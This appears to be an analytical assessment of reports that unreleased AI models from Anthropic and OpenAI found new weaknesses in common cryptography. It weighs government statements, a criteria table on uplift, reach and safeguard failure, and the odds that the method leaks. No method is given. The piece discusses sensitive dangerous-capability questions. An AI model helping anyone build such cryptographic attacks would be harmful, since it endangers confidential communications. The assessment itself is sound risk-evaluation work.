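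These findings are separate from research Anthropic published a few days earlier on the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, assessed that research and remained confident in them. According to the joint statement, the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect the standards either.

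Officials had offered both reassurance and warnings. On 2 December, three US agencies said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards, *Feds* reports (Matishak and Martin, 2026). In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026).

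Both descriptions can be true if only a few governments could exploit the weaknesses. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says roughly this in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), where he calls the discovery new and valid but does not expect criminals to be able to use it.

| Criterion | Met on 5 December 2026? |
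|---|---|
| Uplift | Probably, for experts, by an unknown amount |
| Unsanctioned harm | No sign of it |
| Reach | Not as far as anyone has disclosed |
| Safeguard failure | Unknown |
| Incident | None known |
| Exhausted tests | Yes |

Nobody has published a trial comparing researchers with and without these models, but the world's other cryptographers are a rough control group. They have spent decades attacking the cryptography in common use, and two companies then each found new weaknesses within months, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the companies haven't said how much of the work the models did, and intelligence agencies may have kept similar discoveries secret. Reading somebody's messages or forging a signature, the tasks that matter, may also remain impractical despite a mathematical weakness. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption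 warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The NSA's guidance suggests a larger version of RSA, a widely used method, as a stopgap, so the agency probably doesn't think that version is broken.

The companies test their models' cryptographic abilities on purpose, and nothing suggests that a model has caused unsanctioned harm by attacking anyone. The tests show that developers can no longer rule out their models being able to find new weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on.

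Limited reach keeps the danger contained. The models are unreleased, and the companies have restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security. However, a written method could be as impossible to recall as downloadable weights if it leaked, and whoever had it might not need the model. As the companies observe, "American labs are not the only research labs", so other developers might also find the same weaknesses.

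They are also strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They gave no failure rate for the safeguards, and it isn't clear whether models already on sale could help with such an attack, so an outsider can only mark this criterion as unknown.

The lack of a known incident is even less reassuring here than usual, because people whose messages are decrypted might never find out. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If somebody records an embassy's messages today and learns to decrypt them in 2030, moving to new encryption in 2027 will protect only the messages sent after the move.

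On this evidence, the ability is probably dangerous, and it is acceptable for the companies to keep the models under tight restrictions. They should not release either model with this ability until they have measured how well the safeguards stop people from getting at it. The public doesn't seem to be in immediate danger, but the risk to government information that must stay secret for decades is probably already serious. This last judgement depends more on the NSA's reaction than on any published evidence. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who was surprised by the agency's warning and called it "quite rare".

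The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, which is a good argument if defenders move faster than the knowledge spreads. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that the method leaks or that a hostile group finds it independently. The cumulative chance is about 13% by the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their own systems to the new standards, and about 63% by the end of 2030, Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems. Martin reports that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, which reduces the exposure before the deadline, but the slowest systems to change may be among the most important.

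The reassurance "not an immediate threat" also needs an expiry date. The companies gave a date for their own migration but didn't say what date or event would make them reconsider the reassurance, though they could do so without revealing the algorithm. The verdict here should lapse at the end of June 2027. People should reopen it sooner if either company prepares to release one of the models, the method leaks, another group reports the same weaknesses, or officials disclose that an attack is practical.
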